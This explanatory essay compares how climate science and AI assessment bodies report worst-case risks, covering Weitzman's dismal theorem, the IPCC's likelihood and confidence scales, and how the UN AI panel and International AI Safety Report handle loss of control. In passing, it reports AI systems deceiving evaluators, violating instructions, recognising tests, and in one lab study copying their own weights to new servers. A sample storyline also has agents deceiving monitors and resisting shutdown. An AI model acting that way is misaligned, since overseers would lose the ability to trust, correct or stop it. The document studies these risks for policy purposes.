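In the worked example, the loss cannot exceed 100. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman examined what happens when nobody knows the maximum loss in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). He called his result the dismal theorem.

The theorem starts from the ordinary idea that money matters more to poor people than to rich ones. Let *C* be people's consumption in about two centuries, after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. Economists often assume that one more unit is worth *C*^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, which Weitzman considers plausible, people consuming half as much as people do today would value an extra unit four times as much, and people consuming 1% as much would value it 10,000 times as much.

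Suppose the growth of consumption, *Y* = ln *C*, follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. If economists know *s*, the average value of an extra unit of future consumption is finite and, ignoring discounting, equals exp(−ημ + η²*s*²/2). An extra unit is enormously valuable in terrible outcomes, but as outcomes get worse, their probability under a bell curve falls even faster than that value rises.

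But nobody knows *s*, the strength of the climate's and the economy's reactions. Economists have to infer it from limited evidence, so they average over the values that fit the evidence. The result is a Student *t* distribution, which resembles a bell curve with fatter tails. Under a bell curve, the chance of landing more than five standard deviations below the mean is about one in 3.5 million. Under a *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, which corresponds to very little data, the chance of landing more than five times the estimated scale below the center is about one in 500.

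This makes the average infinite. Far out in the tail, the probability now shrinks only as a power of the distance |*Y*|, while the value of an extra unit grows as exp(η|*Y*|), and an exponential eventually outgrows any power. More data thin the tail, but no finite amount makes the average finite. Taken literally, this result means people today should give up almost everything to provide one guaranteed unit for that future. The theorem covers only the value of an extra unit, but when η is above 1 the expected loss of welfare is unbounded too.

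Weitzman did not take the infinity literally, and removed it by setting a floor under consumption at the level where civilisation ends. He tied the floor to a number λ, which measures how much people would pay to reduce the risk of reaching it. For η = 2, his formulas imply that a society with a probability *p* of reaching the floor would give up a share 1 − 1/(1 + *p*λ) of its consumption to remove the danger. If *p* is 0.5% and λ is 100, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, the share is 33%. If λ is 1,000, on the view that a civilisation is worth more than the people in it, the share is 83%. The answer is now finite, but it depends on a guess, because nobody knows the right λ.

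Weitzman concluded that economists who leave out the tail bear the burden of proof. He illustrated the danger with a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the world by more than 10°C, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain". They include slow effects, such as methane from thawing soils, that the usual estimates of climate sensitivity omit.

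### What survives Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus of Yale, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied within months in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009). He accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but thought the theorem applied only under limited conditions. A longer draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), sets out his objections.

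One objection is that Weitzman's original assumption places too high a value on avoiding ruin. If a killer asteroid might hit the Earth and $10 trillion would deflect it, the assumption implies that the world should pay even if the probability of an impact is 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept tiny risks of annihilation when prevention is ruinously expensive. If extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is no longer infinite.

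The theorem also requires more than fat tails. In Nordhaus's simplified version, where the probability of a very low consumption *c* shrinks like *c*^*k*, the average stays finite as long as risk aversion, η, is less than *k* + 1. To estimate *k*, he looked at falls in output across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Wars and commodity price shocks caused most of the worst falls. He found *k* to be about 3, so the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally observe. This is useful evidence about wars and depressions but weak evidence about the end of civilisation, because a ruined country can trade with its neighbours or receive aid from them, which a ruined planet could not do.

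Nordhaus also used ice cores to argue that climate sensitivity can't exceed about 12°C, which would cut off the tail. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of argument, replying that even with a firm limit on the temperature, nobody knows how much damage such heat would do. Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, the tail risk they pose would have no bearing on what a government should do.

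Nordhaus himself makes a less dramatic claim, that rare events can matter to a policy without making it impossible to choose one. In his example, a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault after considering only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then adds rarer ones to its calculations. If the right distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever settling, the city has no best policy. Nordhaus calls this strong tail dominance. If the distance settles well above 100 metres, the tail matters but the city can still plan. Nordhaus found no convincing real case of strong tail dominance, though he found that tail events are sometimes "of extreme importance". Nordhaus (2011) concluded in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies.

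Weitzman did not insist on the infinity either. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), he wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form, and that he would still worry if Nordhaus's corrections cut his 5% figure to 2%. Both economists therefore support the practical test of adding rarer and worse outcomes to the analysis and seeing whether the decision changes. The researcher needs only this test, because the tail supplied most of the expected loss in the worked example without any infinity.

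Both men also mentioned AI in passing. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes, though he felt that climate change was the more critical danger. Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" among the exotic possibilities that justify attention to tails.

### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) urged climate scientists to take the worst cases much more seriously. They called the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide collapse or human extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic", and cited studies which found that IPCC reports give too little coverage to warming of 3°C or more, given its likelihood. They blamed this neglect on the 1.5°C and 2°C targets, which drew research towards milder futures, and on a scientific culture that avoids drama.

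The group wanted to study how disasters combine, as when a cyclone destroys a power grid just before a deadly heatwave. They also tried to define terms more clearly, using "global catastrophe" to mean the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within years or decades. One of their reasons was that research in the 1980s on "nuclear winter", the cold and dark that might follow a nuclear war, had roused public concern and helped disarmament.

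Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that catastrophes deserve scientific study but denied that scientists neglect them. The high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 and its successor account for about half the mentions of scenarios in recent IPCC reports on impacts. Under emissions that Burgess and colleagues find more plausible, warming reaches 2.1°C to 3.5°C by 2100 and costs roughly 2% to 15% of world output. Even with pessimistic assumptions about growth, people in most countries would be more than twice as rich as today.

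*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that counting scenarios does not measure research on catastrophe. This is a fair point, because a scientist can use a high-emissions scenario to study wheat yields without asking whether a society might collapse. Both sides can therefore be right, since climate science may have overused extreme emissions scenarios while still doing too little research on extreme consequences.

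The reply also calculates how small risks add up. A climate catastrophe could begin at any of five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the direct impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. This is not an estimate of the actual danger, because the 99% is an assumption, and with 99.9% the result would be about 0.5%. Kemp and colleagues note that the layers are not really independent. If failures tend to happen together, the chance of at least one is lower than 5%, although several at once would presumably do more harm.

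Other critics considered the research necessary but feared that it would make climate change look unsolvable and leave people too hopeless to act (Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga, 2022, *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*).

### The evidence dilemma

The main argument for talking about AI's worst case early is that proof may come too late. The International AI Safety Report calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before the evidence is clear may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait, they may lose the chance to act. The United Nations (2026) described the same problem as a crucial challenge for decision makers when its scientific panel on AI published its first findings. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

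Scientists couldn't give that guarantee for many technologies, so its absence doesn't show that the danger is large. Whether a government should wait depends on how likely it is to get a clear warning in time. Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% probability and would cost 100, and precautions that cost 1 would completely prevent it. A government that waits spends nothing if there is no danger. If there is, it spends 1 when a warning arrives in time, which happens with probability *w*, and loses 100 when it doesn't. The expected cost of waiting is 0.05 × (*w* + 100 × (1 − *w*)), which is less than the cost of acting now only when *w* is above about 81%.

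Two people who agree on the 5% can therefore still give the minister opposite advice. One expects AI to cause a series of smaller accidents first, which would make *w* high. The other expects systems to behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to. Bengio's statement also mentioned growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, which supports both views. It is a warning that came before any catastrophe, but also a reason to trust later safety tests less. The early-warning research that Narayanan and Kapoor now plan makes sense on either view, because it would raise *w*.

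### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If expected loss alone determines government spending, anyone can justify any amount of it by describing a large enough disaster. A one-in-a-billion chance of losing a quadrillion dollars has an expected cost of a million dollars, and the person describing the disaster can always raise that figure by claiming a larger loss, with Nordhaus's asteroid as the extreme case.

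Weitzman refused to treat small probabilities as zero, because any cut-off is arbitrary. Instead, he looked at the evidence that each probability is small. Astronomers' data suggest that an asteroid collision on the scale he had in mind happens about once in 100 million years. Countless mutations have occurred in nature over millions of years, which makes it unlikely that genetically modified crops will overrun wild plants. He saw no comparable evidence about a sudden injection of greenhouse gases on today's scale.

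The same lack of evidence about AI is a reason not to dismiss the danger, but it can't establish the danger by itself. If it could, any new and poorly understood technology would count as a potential apocalypse. The advocates' better reply is that their argument about AI doesn't depend on absurdly small probabilities. A 5% chance is far higher than one in a billion, and governments routinely prepare for events that are less than 5% likely. This reply works only if the 5% estimate is roughly right, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

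### Worst cases on the other side

Precautions can also do serious harm. Burgess and colleagues cite the overpopulation scares of the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to China's one-child policy and, through it, to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. They also cite Sri Lanka, where a government worried about pollution banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides in 2021 and helped cause an agricultural and economic crisis. The Sri Lankan case is weak evidence about worst-case warnings, because pollution is an everyday concern. The Chinese case is much more relevant, because fear of a catastrophe helped the government justify extreme coercion.

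Kemp and colleagues reply that reassuring misinformation can also produce dangerous policies, and that research on nuclear winter strengthened popular movements and international agreements. These examples mostly show that a warning's effect depends on who responds to it and how.

Supporters of worst-case thinking sometimes use the minimax rule, which Kemp and colleagues recommend for highly uncertain problems. Under this rule, people choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This yields a clear choice only when some policies could end in catastrophe and others could not. Suppose the worst outcome of building powerful AI is that it kills everyone, and the worst outcome of banning it is that a pandemic kills everyone when AI could have found a cure. The two policies then rank equally, even if one outcome is much more likely than the other.

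Kemp and colleagues describe a real choice of this kind. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere would reflect sunlight and cool the planet, and the median result might be better than the warming it offsets. But if something interrupted the spraying, temperatures would jump, so the tail might be worse. For the same reason, a researcher who gives the minister the worst case for AI should also give her the worst case for each proposed response. The worst case for a strict licensing system might be a few companies or governments with unchecked control of the technology. For a ban, it might include decades without medicines that AI would have helped to discover.

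### Who decides what is plausible

"Worst plausible outcome" is a less scientific category than it sounds. Kemp and colleagues admit that the word "plausible" is "necessarily ambiguous". In their own paper, for example, they mapped future heat with a scenario they called medium-high, but Burgess and colleagues called it implausible because it assumes heavy use of coal and no climate policy.

The British government decides how bad a case to plan for by describing a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for the dangers in its National Risk Register, which range from pandemics to power failures. This scenario is the worst version of an event that could plausibly happen, excluding highly unlikely variations. Officials rate its likelihood and impact, and departments use it to plan in proportion to the danger. Hospitals, for example, can prepare for a severe pandemic without preparing for one that kills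 everybody.

The rule would suit some dangers from AI well. Officials could plan for a week-long attack on the electricity grid by AI agents, because engineers know how grids fail and what repairs would take. The rule is harder to apply to human extinction. In the worked example, officials who considered 5% "highly unlikely" would set aside the catastrophe and plan only for the outcomes that make up the remaining 28% of the expected loss. The rule keeps planning practical by removing part of the tail, so somebody has to decide how much to remove.

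Insurance regulators openly set an acceptable risk of ruin and require insurers to hold enough capital to stay within it. Bettis, Dietz and Silver suggest in *The risk of climate ruin* (2016) that societies could likewise decide how large a risk of "climate ruin" they will accept. Scientists have no special authority to make that choice for others. Kemp and colleagues would involve citizens through organised public deliberation, and they argue in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) that the assessment of extreme risks has to be "legitimate and democratic".

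Citizens can decide how much risk to accept, but they need someone to tell them how large the risk is. Describing how a catastrophe could happen isn't enough, because known mechanisms and evidence rule out very little about AI systems that don't exist yet. A researcher who leads with extinction when briefing a minister has already judged it likely enough to be worth the minister's time, and the minister can reasonably ask for the probability behind that judgement.

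## The case for reporting the whole range

People who favour reporting the whole range would give the minister that probability along with the most likely outcome, the worst plausible outcome and an account of how far experts disagree. They think a researcher who passes on only one part of the range is making a choice that belongs to the minister. The researcher doesn't know how much risk the government will accept, or even which decision the minister has to make. The minister may need only the most likely outcome to plan AI training for civil servants, but she also needs to know what could go badly wrong if she is deciding whether AI agents may run the electricity grid.

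The IPCC has practised reporting the whole range for longer than any AI body, and its rules are precise enough to copy. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* that sound decisions depend on information about the full range of consequences and their probabilities. They encouraged lead authors to describe the tails, in numbers where possible and in words elsewhere.

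### The IPCC's two scales

Before 2010, the IPCC's working groups expressed uncertainty in different ways. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017), the physical scientists mostly stated likelihoods, while the group that studies impacts mixed likelihoods with levels of confidence. Mastrandrea and colleagues gave all the working groups the same two scales, and the IPCC used them again in its 2021 report.

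Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and the main scale has seven terms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | No more than 33% |
| Very unlikely | No more than 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | No more than 1% |

The terms overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". A 10% chance of catastrophe and a 0.1% chance are both "very unlikely", although the expected loss is a hundred times larger at 10%. Readers also tend to understand the words differently from their definitions. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give numbers when they know enough, and for catastrophes that is clearly better.

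Confidence describes how far to trust a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula determines the level, but more evidence and more agreement both raise it. A level of confidence is not a probability. When Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, express low confidence in a projected decrease of Antarctic sea ice, they mean that the evidence is weak, not that a decrease is unlikely.

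The authors choose a scale based on how much they know. If they understand a process poorly or can't measure it, they should give only the ratings for evidence and agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. If they know the direction of a change or its rough size, they can usually add a level of confidence. They should state the probability of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. When the evidence is overwhelming, they can state a fact, as Allan and colleagues do when they call it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the climate. The same authors report only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" that humans have contributed to Antarctica's loss of ice.

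Mastrandrea and colleagues also forbid authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". By that rule, someone who has no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe shouldn't put the chance at 50%.

### How the IPCC reports extreme sea-level rise

The IPCC's sea level projections are its best example of reporting an outcome whose probability nobody can calculate. The ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica might break up faster than most models predict, and scientists disagree about how. In 2007 the IPCC left such rapid changes out of its main projections. In 2021 it included them, but reported them separately from better-understood processes.

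Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) explain the method, which several of them had helped to develop, in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*. The IPCC's authors started with several probability distributions, each based on a different way of modelling the ice. Suppose one model gives a 66% chance that the sea rises by 0.6 to 0.9 metres, and another gives a 66% chance of 0.7 to 1.0 metres. The combined range runs from the lowest figure to the highest, 0.6 to 1.0 metres. Both models give that range at least a 66% chance, so the IPCC's authors can call it "likely" without deciding which model is right. The more the models disagree, the wider the combined range.

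The authors first did this for the processes they could project with medium confidence. Under very high emissions, this gave a rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100, according to *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a summary by ICCI, an organisation concerned with the world's ice. They then calculated a wider range, with low confidence, by adding a model in which tall Antarctic ice cliffs collapse and a study of ice-sheet experts' judgements. They attached no likelihood term to this range.

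They also described a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", an account of how a chain of events could lead to an extreme outcome. In the storyline, floating ice shelves around Antarctica disintegrate early, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected. Under high emissions, these events could together add more than a metre to the rise by 2100. The IPCC warned policymakers that it could not rule out a rise "approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150" under very high emissions, as quoted by RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. The top of the ordinary range for 2150 is 1.88 metres.

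The authors couldn't say how unlikely the much worse outcome is, but a coastal planner can see it alongside the expected range, the events that would cause it and the weakness of the evidence. In its headline statements, the IPCC told governments that such outcomes "are part of risk assessment".

### What the AI bodies report

The two AI assessment bodies have adopted parts of this approach. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030, developed by the OECD. If progress stalls, AI systems will quickly do tasks that take people hours, but still make things up and need close supervision. If it slows, they will be useful assistants. If rapid progress continues, they will complete many professional tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, they will match or surpass people at cognitive work. Each scenario has a historical precedent.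 For example, airliners stopped getting much faster after about 1960, while DNA sequencing improved at an increasing rate for two decades.

Bengio and colleagues advise governments to plan for several of these scenarios. Without probabilities, though, a minister may give all four equal attention. Later evidence favours the faster scenarios. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found in July that progress had not slowed and was potentially accelerating.

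AI has already outpaced one of the forecasts that Bengio and colleagues reported. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2030. The UN panel put the best FrontierMath score in 2026 at 88%. A minister can't tell from the 50% forecast alone whether the experts thought such fast progress would be slightly surprising or almost impossible. She would also need the outer percentiles, which is a good argument for reporting the whole range even on ordinary questions.

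Bengio and colleagues give no numbers when they describe the disagreement over loss of control. Some experts consider it implausible, because they think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how severe it could be. This is milder than the wording of the 2025 edition, which said that some experts thought loss of control likely. A minister who reads only the 2026 chapter could easily miss that group.

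The chapter is more useful on why experts disagree. Loss of control would require AI systems that can escape human control, that tend to use this ability, and that people deploy where they can do serious harm, and experts disagree about all three conditions. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) to new servers. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence up to December 2025 that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control.

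They do print probabilities for a related question, whether AI progress will speed up enough to fit six years' worth into two. AI experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, gave it 8%. The superforecasters' figure rose to 18% on the assumption that AI beats human researchers at month-long projects. A minister can learn more from these figures than from "some experts" and "others", because she can see how large the disagreement is and how much of it depends on a testable assumption.

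The UN panel aims for a "balanced" analysis, which it defines as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". This rule is sensible for handling data, but it doesn't settle how much space to give a possible catastrophe for which there is little data. The panel's best-known finding is that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate their instructions, and that they already do in some cases. This finding doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe.

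The panel gives no probability for loss of control. It says the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more agency, but not from what level or to what level. It also doesn't describe the spread of expert opinion on the question, although its mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus. The co-chairs expressed stronger views in a separate message.

The panel also lists seven examples of areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions:

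- whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies
- how AI will affect jobs
- how much AI helps terrorists and other private groups to make chemical or biological weapons
- how much energy, water and other resources AI uses
- what effects the global AI supply chain has
- whether the rules and standards for AI work
- how AI affects individuals, culture and society over time

Loss of control is not on the list, which is strange because the UN panel itself says that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. The list only gives examples, so the omission doesn't mean that the panel considers the question settled.

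The same panel does report a whole range for the economy. Its cautious forecasts have AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and its most extreme scenario has output rising tenfold while wages fall sharply. Between them, it gives the median forecast from a large survey, in which American productivity grows about 1.2% a year by 2030, or nearly 2% if AI advances rapidly. The panel could report loss of control in a similar way if it had a comparable survey.

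### A sample statement

An AI risk statement in the IPCC's form might look like this, with blanks for the assessors to fill.

> AI agents sometimes violate their instructions **[fact or level of confidence]**. It is **[likelihood]** that humans will permanently lose control of AI systems by 2100. Individual experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe between **[lowest]** and **[highest]**, with a median of **[median]**. If developers gave highly capable, misaligned agents access to critical infrastructure, humans would lose control of them **[level of confidence]**. In a high-impact storyline, agents deceive their monitors, copy themselves to computers their developers don't control and defeat all attempts to stop them **[evidence and agreement]**.

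| Part of the statement | What current evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Agents violate instructions | Fact. Researchers have observed it repeatedly. |
| Likelihood of losing control by 2100 | No likelihood term. The IPCC's rules would allow only "limited evidence, low agreement", with an explanation of what the outcome depends on. |
| Experts' probabilities | Below 1% to above 90%. The median was 5% in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, but people's definitions and dates differ. |
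| What would happen if developers deployed such agents | Low confidence at most, because Bengio and colleagues found a lack of detailed models of the threat. |
| Storyline | "Limited evidence, low agreement". Laboratory studies have shown early versions of some steps, but not the whole sequence. |

The ratings are illustrative, and another assessor might change some of them. The minister most wants to know the likelihood of losing control, but any number would be hard to justify, and a researcher who followed the IPCC's rules strictly would not give her one.

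The sea-level chapter suggests a solution. It included expert judgements in a range labelled "low confidence" and did not turn that range into a likelihood. An AI panel could publish experts' probabilities in the same way, along with the exact question each expert answered. The minister would then have the numbers and a clear warning that little evidence supports them.

### What a minister can do with a wide range

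People can base some decisions on a range as wide as "somewhere between 1% and 90%", although the most common complaint is that nobody can. The $10 billion safety programme in the earlier example, which would halve the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, was worth its cost at any probability above 0.02%. Every figure in the experts' range is higher than that, so the minister can approve the programme without knowing which expert is right. If a programme with the same effect cost $10 trillion, the probability would have to be above 20%, and she couldn't tell from the range whether it is.

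Coastal planners have found ways to use wide ranges. Kopp and colleagues describe guidance that California issued in 2018. For decisions where planners could tolerate more risk, it recommended the 83rd percentile of projected sea-level rise. Where they could tolerate almost none, it recommended an extreme scenario based on a global rise of 2.5 metres by 2100. Planners can therefore use the same science to choose different flood defences for a footpath and a power station on the same beach.

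For expensive choices, planners can start with measures they are unlikely to regret and agree in advance how to respond if conditions reach certain thresholds. A government could likewise require companies to report AI incidents now, and commit to stricter rules once AI agents can copy themselves without help. Relying on thresholds is riskier for AI than for the coast, because tide gauges measure the sea directly, while AI models increasingly recognise when people are testing them. A government might therefore not learn in time that agents had crossed the threshold.

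### How much weight to give outlying views

Combining everyone's estimates into one range gives extreme views a lot of influence. If 99 experts put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 20%, and one more says 99.99%, the range becomes 1% to 99.99%. Adding an opinion can widen such a range but never narrow it. An equally extreme optimist would lower the bottom of the range in the same way.

The IPCC limits this problem by sorting projections according to the evidence for them. Projections that included collapsing ice cliffs appeared in the low-confidence range, so they were reported without widening the likely range. A sea-level assessment for Maryland went further and moved its less certain projections from the main table to the text below it, out of concern that readers who saw both sets in tables would miss the difference in confidence.

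Sorting AI forecasts is harder, because there are no established models of loss of control to compare. The best substitute is probably to show how many experts hold each view. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before any discussion, because groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. If an AI panel published these initial estimates, the minister could see whether a 90% estimate came from one member or from fifteen.

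Reporting how many experts hold each view prevents one person's view from looking like half of a divided field, though the count doesn't measure the strength of the evidence, and a small minority may turn out to be right. The count also shows that experts can't leave all the weighing of evidence to the minister, because someone has to decide whom to ask and which projections belong in the main table. The minister can't check those decisions unless the panel explains them.

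### Readers who choose the end they like

A wide range lets politicians quote whichever number suits them. Someone who opposes regulation can cite the experts whose estimates are near zero, someone who wants a ban can cite those above 90%, and both can credit the same official report. A single estimate prevents this only within one report, since a politician who dislikes it can look for another expert.

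Honest readers make mistakes with ranges too. Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that used the IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections without help from an IPCC author. Four of them treated the likely range as having a 90% chance of containing the true value, when the IPCC meant about 66%, so they put the chance of a result outside the range at 10% instead of about a third. The 2013 report also warned that a collapse of Antarctic ice could add several tenths of a metre to sea-level rise. Four of the five assessments tried to allow for a rise above the likely range, but only one cited that warning as a reason.

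Kopp and colleagues recommend putting the uncertainty in the figures and tables, because readers copy those without the caveats. In 2021 the IPCC did this by showing low-confidence projections alongside the likely ranges. For AI risk estimates, this would mean printing the median, the spread and the quality of the evidence in the same table.

Political leaders can legitimately draw policy conclusions from a range. When the UN panel released its report, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait", as UN News (2026) reported. The panel's mandate doesn't allow it to prescribe policy, but advocates of reporting the whole range leave such judgements to political leaders like Guterres. He would have misused the report only if he had presented his advice as the panel's finding.

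Governments can follow California and decide in advance which part of the range to use for each kind of decision, which makes it harder to choose the convenient end later. A minister who has already agreed to judge AI in power stations by the worst plausible case can't easily switch to the median when a company complains about the cost.

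## The case for each expert saying what they believe

Reporting the whole range takes time, and the researcher has only one minute. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described this problem in a 1989 interview with *Discover* magazine. He said that as scientists, he and his colleagues had to include all "the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But as human beings, they also wanted to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and he said this required public support and therefore media coverage. So they had to "offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements" and hardly mention their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. He said each scientist had to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, and he hoped that meant being both.

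Critics have often quoted him without that last sentence. ClimateSight's *the schneider quote* (2009), a blog post, compares the original with the version in a *Detroit News* editorial. The newspaper also cut the caveats, the wish to reduce the risk and the words about a bind. Its version skips from scientists being human beings as well to their needing scary scenarios "to do that", so "that" no longer refers to anything. The cuts turned a complaint about the pressure on scientists into a recommendation to exaggerate. In 1996 the economist Julian Simon went further, quoting Schneider in the newsletter of the American Physical Society as advising scientists to "consider stretching the truth". Schneider had never said it, and Simon told the editor so only after the issue had gone to print. The Pacific Research Institute, a think tank, also presents Schneider as believing it was legitimate to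 suppress one's doubts.

Several readers of the ClimateSight post thought the full quotation was no better, because a scientist shouldn't weigh honesty against anything. They have a point about the wording, since "we have to" can mean "the media force us to" or "we should". But in his reply to Simon, Schneider wrote that he disdained soundbites and had campaigned against the idea that the end justifies the means. To get out of the bind, he suggested that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and write longer articles and books for people who want the caveats. One of his metaphors compared the effect of greenhouse gases to loading dice, because they make hot summers more likely although no single summer proves their effect.

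In *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication*, the climate scientist Judith Curry (2011) objects that the bind applies only to scientists who want to influence policy, not to those who explain their latest research to a journalist. This doesn't help the AI researcher much, because the minister wants to know whether to worry, and any answer that fits into a minute leaves something out.

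Schneider's own practice is more helpful. In a televised discussion shortly before his death in 2010, he said that leaving out either the better or the worst cases would be irresponsible. He also said that he wouldn't take "10% risks" with the planet's life support system, and that this was a matter of his personal values. The researcher could likewise say that she thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and that she personally finds that far too high, but that the minister may weigh it differently.

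### Why a hedged warning can sound insincere

Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the supposed trade-off between honesty and effectiveness is mostly imaginary. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urges people to say what they believe "loudly and often", because listeners will treat a concern as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it.

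Listeners also compare what a speaker fears with what she asks for. Soares cites SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. Soares asks why anyone who expected AI to kill everybody would propose annual reports, and thinks politicians found the mismatch "fishy". Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the established companies. Soares took this to mean that they saw the warnings as an ordinary industry's attempt to protect itself.

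His argument can be put in numbers. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 50% chance that a campaigner truly fears extinction. She assumes that one in ten sincere campaigners would ask only for annual reports, and that nine in ten insincere ones would. If the campaigner makes that request, she should lower the chance to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. But politicians often ask for less than they want, so she may assume that six in ten sincere campaigners would do so too. The chance is then 0.6/(0.6 + 0.9), or 40%. A modest request therefore damages a campaigner's credibility less if the listener thinks it is tactical, and the campaigner can tell her that it is.

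Soares admits that the veto doesn't settle the matter. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares puts more weight on the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also describes a dinner where the boldest thing other guests would tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran build nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that this could start in as little as three years.

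These stories show that some officials will listen to a blunt warning, but not that they will act on it. Most elected officials declined to comment on the book, and no member of Congress who praised it privately would endorse it publicly. The friend found the endorsements surprising but still wasn't sure a bolder bill would have done better.

### Do very high estimates discredit the concern?

Some people who share MIRI's worries wish it would sound less certain. They say a probability above 99% seems crazy to most listeners and takes a long and disputed argument to defend. A listener who rejects the number may also reject the much simpler claim that nobody should build a smarter species without good reason to think it safe. These critics would rather tell the public that experts are completely split, so nobody knows whether superintelligence would be safe, which they think is easier to believe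 and alarming enough.

MIRI's defenders answer that people who are sure would be dishonest to say "we're really not sure". They add that an organisation which promised to repeat the consensus might have to argue against its own beliefs. But the critics aren't asking anyone to lie, because "experts are split" is true whoever says it. An expert whose estimate is 80% can give her own figure and add that the median in AI Impacts' survey was 5%. An expert at 5% should likewise mention the colleagues who are above 80%. The minister ought to hear these reasons to doubt the expert she is listening to.

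An expert who puts the risk at 5% can also say candidly that the danger is real and that governments are doing too little about it. Soares has complained that experts who waver between 25% and 90% tell officials only that they are uncertain, even though they are confident that the race to build superintelligence is reckless. That complaint is fair for those who hold that view. Others at 25% think a badly designed halt could make things worse, and they would misrepresent their views if they simply said "stop".

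### The UN co-chairs' two voices

In July 2026 Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, issued two statements as co-chairs of the UN's scientific panel on AI. They presented a cautious report that all 40 members had agreed on. In a separate message, they said the race for competitive advantage was leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

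Ressa explained the difference at the launch, calling the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The members wrote it in about a month and a half, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She also said that careful, hedged warnings lose to louder ones, which is close to Soares's view.

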